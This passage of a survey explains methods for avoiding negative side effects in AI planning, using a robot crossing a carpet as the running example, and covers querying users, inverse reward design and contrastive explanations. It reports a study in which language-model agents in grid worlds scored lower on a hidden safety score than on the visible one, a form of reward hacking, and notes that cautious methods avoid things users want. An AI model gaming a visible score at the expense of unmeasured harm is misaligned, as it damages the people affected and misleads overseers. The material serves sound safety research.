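| Blocked goals | – | – | 1 |

Minimising changes did little to keep the robot out of others' way. In one floor-painting problem, it cut the number of changes from 6 to 2 but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Protecting goals worked much better, but finding a plan took between 14 and 97 seconds, plus up to 17 seconds for the compilation, compared with at most half a second per problem for ordinary planning.

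The main weakness is that somebody has to list the goals worth protecting. A goal missing from the list has a weight of zero, just as the carpet did. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot might disrupt unlisted goals even more to protect the listed ones. The method also considers only what others can do immediately after the robot finishes.

The planning model must also represent the damage. People usually write planning models by hand for one task, and these models often have no facts about vases or carpets. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* argues that side effects may become a more important problem as planners start to use models learned from data. Such models may describe much more of the world, so a planner would also have more side effects to detect.

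A cost that compares the final state with the starting state also penalises changes the robot didn't cause, so the robot might stop other people from moving their own furniture. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) instead compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, and penalises only changes for the worse. Even then, some damage may be unavoidable. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) gives the example of a car that has to drive through puddles because every road to its destination has them.

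Language models that choose actions themselves also cause side effects. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, ran four models from 2025 through small grid worlds, each with a visible score and a hidden one that measures safety. In the test for side effects, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the hidden score is lower if it leaves the box somewhere hard to move it from. All four models scored 6 to 10 points lower on the hidden score than on the visible one, where the maximum for both is about 45. The prompts didn't describe the goal or the rules, so the test shows how the models act when they haven't been told about the box. When the researchers trained smaller models on the visible score in other grid worlds, that score rose but the hidden one didn't improve.

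### Asking which changes are acceptable

A robot can also ask the user before it makes a change. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) sort the features of a home into those the robot may change, those it must not change, and those it isn't sure it may change. The robot treats the uncertain ones as forbidden until the user gives permission.

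In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Other routes involve opening a door, and some of these also involve moving one of two boxes, which might contain something fragile. Asking about every object in the building would be tedious, so the robot first works out which answers could affect its plan:

1. It finds the best plan on the assumption that it may change anything. This plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet is worth asking about.
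2. It forbids dirtying the carpet and plans again. The new plan moves a box and opens the door, so both go on the list.
3. It repeats this with different combinations of the listed features forbidden, until no new features appear.

The final list contains the carpet, the door and two boxes. A third box and another door never appear on it, because no answer about them would change the plan. The robot can then ask one question about a limited number of features. It chooses these features by minimax regret, the rule Regan and Boutilier used to recommend plans.

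Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated trials on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Their algorithm always found the question with the lowest maximum regret and was much faster than checking every possible question. A simpler method that built its question greedily often did as well when the question could cover only a few carpets. The algorithm's advantage was largest when all ten carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about four.

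In these trials, the robot already knew one route without carpets. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) deals with a robot that knows no permitted route and has to keep asking until it finds one or proves that none exists. Suppose two routes both cross a carpet, and one also requires moving a box while the other requires opening a door. There is a 50% chance that the user will allow the robot to dirty the carpet, and a 60% chance for each of the other changes. Asking about the carpet first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a no rules out both routes. Asking about the box or the door first takes 2.24, even though a yes is more likely.

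The main weakness of both methods is that the user can only allow or forbid a change. Someone who would accept a dirty carpet to save an hour, but not to save a minute, cannot say so. The methods turn an unstated preference into a hard constraint or drop it. They also assume that every answer is correct, that the user understands the question, and that the model has a feature for everything that matters.

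More recent work applies the same idea to agents that use software tools. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) points out that a system can understand an instruction correctly and still act wrongly if it ignores consent or the effects on other people. It recommends showing a preview before acting, with stronger checks for changes that are hard to undo. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) requires an agent that can ask a mentor for help to approach the mentor's performance while the rate at which it asks falls towards zero.

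Showing agents what not to do doesn't necessarily teach them to ask when a request is ambiguous. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes training small agents on examples of actions they must not take. None of the trained versions learned to ask which contact the user meant when a request could refer to more than one.

### Treating the cost function as evidence

A third response is to doubt the cost function itself. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the weights a designer writes down as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes that the designer had certain environments in mind and chose weights that produce good behaviour there, so the weights provide little evidence about anything those environments didn't contain.

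Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote, and $w$ the weights the designer may really have. The probability of $w$ is

$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\propto\frac{e^{\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ describes the behaviour that the written weights produce in the designer's test environment, so $w\cdot\tilde\phi$ is how good that behaviour would be under $w$. $P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before seeing the written weights, and a higher $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. $Z(w)$ sums the exponential term over all the weights the designer could have written.

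Suppose there is a 50% chance that the firewood robot's designer doesn't mind a dirty carpet and a 50% chance that the designer minds it as much as 30 minutes' work. The designer could have set the penalty to 0 or 30, and chose 0. If the test house had bare floors, both penalties would have produced the same route, so the probability that the designer minds stays at 50%.

If the test house had the same carpet, a penalty of 0 would have sent the robot across it, and a designer who minds would probably have noticed. With $\beta=0.2$, the probability that the designer minds then falls to about 0.5%. If the test house had no such carpet, the zero is no evidence of whether the designer minds.

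The robot then draws several sets of weights from this distribution and chooses the route with the best worst case (the maximin rule). After tests on bare floors, crossing the carpet could cost 39, while going round it always costs 10, so the robot goes round.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this by measuring how often a robot drove onto lava in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The designer's map contained only dirt, grass and a target, but 5% of the squares in the test map were lava. In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava but had no reliable weight for it. The new method reliably avoided lava, while a robot that took the written weights literally often drove through it.

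In a harder version, the robot had no category for lava and received 50 sensor readings from each square. It still mostly avoided lava when the designer's weights applied directly to the readings, because the readings for lava were unlike any in the designer's map. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target. A small set of labels can therefore hide evidence that something is unfamiliar.

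The main weakness is that a cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things the user would like, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. The method also needs the designer's real weights, or something close to them, to be among the possibilities it considers. The experiment used simulated designers, and real ones may make more systematic mistakes.

Two papers from 2018 gather more evidence from the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, the designer writes a separate objective for each environment, and the method combines them. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues ask the designer to compare possible objectives. Their method substantially outperformed the original inverse reward design method in test environments.

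Marklund and colleagues' 2026 result applies to any fixed objective that current development methods produce, which is another reason not to treat a written objective as final. Their remedy is different, though. They show that limiting an AI system's capabilities by the right amount can avoid catastrophe and still produce valuable results.

### Whether users notice the wrong priorities

If none of these methods prevents the error, the user may still catch it by looking at the plan. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) tested whether explaining a planner's trade-offs makes this easier. Its robot delivers packages in a building, and the cost function combines travel time, expected collisions and how much the robot intrudes on private areas.

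For each of these three costs, the system looks for an alternative plan that reduces it. It shows the user this plan, lists the other costs that would rise, and explains that the robot rejected the plan because the improvement didn't outweigh those increases. For example, the robot might reject a route that is 5 minutes shorter because it has 0.4 more expected collisions. This implies that its planner treats a collision as at least as bad as a 12.5-minute delay. A user who disagrees knows that the weights are wrong.

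The study recruited 99 people online. The researchers gave each participant a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel, to use as their own preferences, so that there was a right answer. Each participant then judged whether each of three plans was the best available at those prices. The robot had planned with the same prices in half of the scenarios and with different ones in the other half. All participants saw the plan on a map with its time, collisions and intrusiveness, and 50 of them also saw the explanations.

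Explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8. (The paper also describes this as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but odds and probabilities aren't the same.) The regression results imply these chances of a correct answer for a typical participant and question:

| Robot's priorities | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the participant's | 68% | 89% |
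| Different from the participant's | 44% | 75% |

Without explanations, people missed mismatches between the robot's priorities and their own more often than they caught them. Their confidence averaged about 2.8 out of 4 whether or not the priorities matched.

Participants missed about a quarter of the mismatches even with explanations, exact prices and access to a calculator. People with only a rough sense of how much a collision should count would probably miss more.

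The study also tested only cases where the weights were wrong, because the robot's costs always covered the same three things that the participants cared about. An explanation of this kind can't reveal a cost that the model leaves out. The firewood robot's only cost is time, so the explanation for its route would be that no faster one exists, which is true.

### How errors in constraints and weights show themselves

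Some errors are easier to detect than others. The table shows what happens when somebody makes different mistakes about the carpet.

| Mistake | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A rule forbids crossing it, and every route does | No plan |
| A rule forbids crossing it, but nobody minds the mud | A slower plan than necessary |
| The rule is missing | A plan that dirties the carpet |
| The weight is too low | A plan that dirties the carpet |
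| The weight is too high | A detour that isn't worth the time |

Only the first mistake stops the planner. The user knows that something is wrong, and the system can look for the conflicting constraints or, as in Zhang and colleagues' 2020 work, ask which ones it may relax. This is the main advantage of a wrong hard constraint over a wrong weight. But a constraint that is too strict may still leave a plan, so the planner won't always stop.

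A wrong weight never causes the planner to report that no plan exists, because the planner can always violate the preference and incur the penalty. The user has to notice that the plan is bad, and participants in Sukkerd and colleagues' study often didn't.

A wrong weight can also be harmless for a long time. If the carpet's weight is 5 when it should be 30, the robot still goes round the carpet while the detour adds only one minute, so months of good plans are evidence only that the weight is above 1. If furniture then blocks the usual way and the detour adds ten minutes, the robot crosses the carpet, although the user would have preferred the detour.

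A system could look for such errors by listing the changes a plan makes that the user didn't request, with the added cost of avoiding each one. For the firewood robot, the list would show that the plan dirties the carpet and that keeping it clean would take one extra minute. The user could then object even if they had never given the carpet a weight, as long as the planning model represents whether the carpet is clean.
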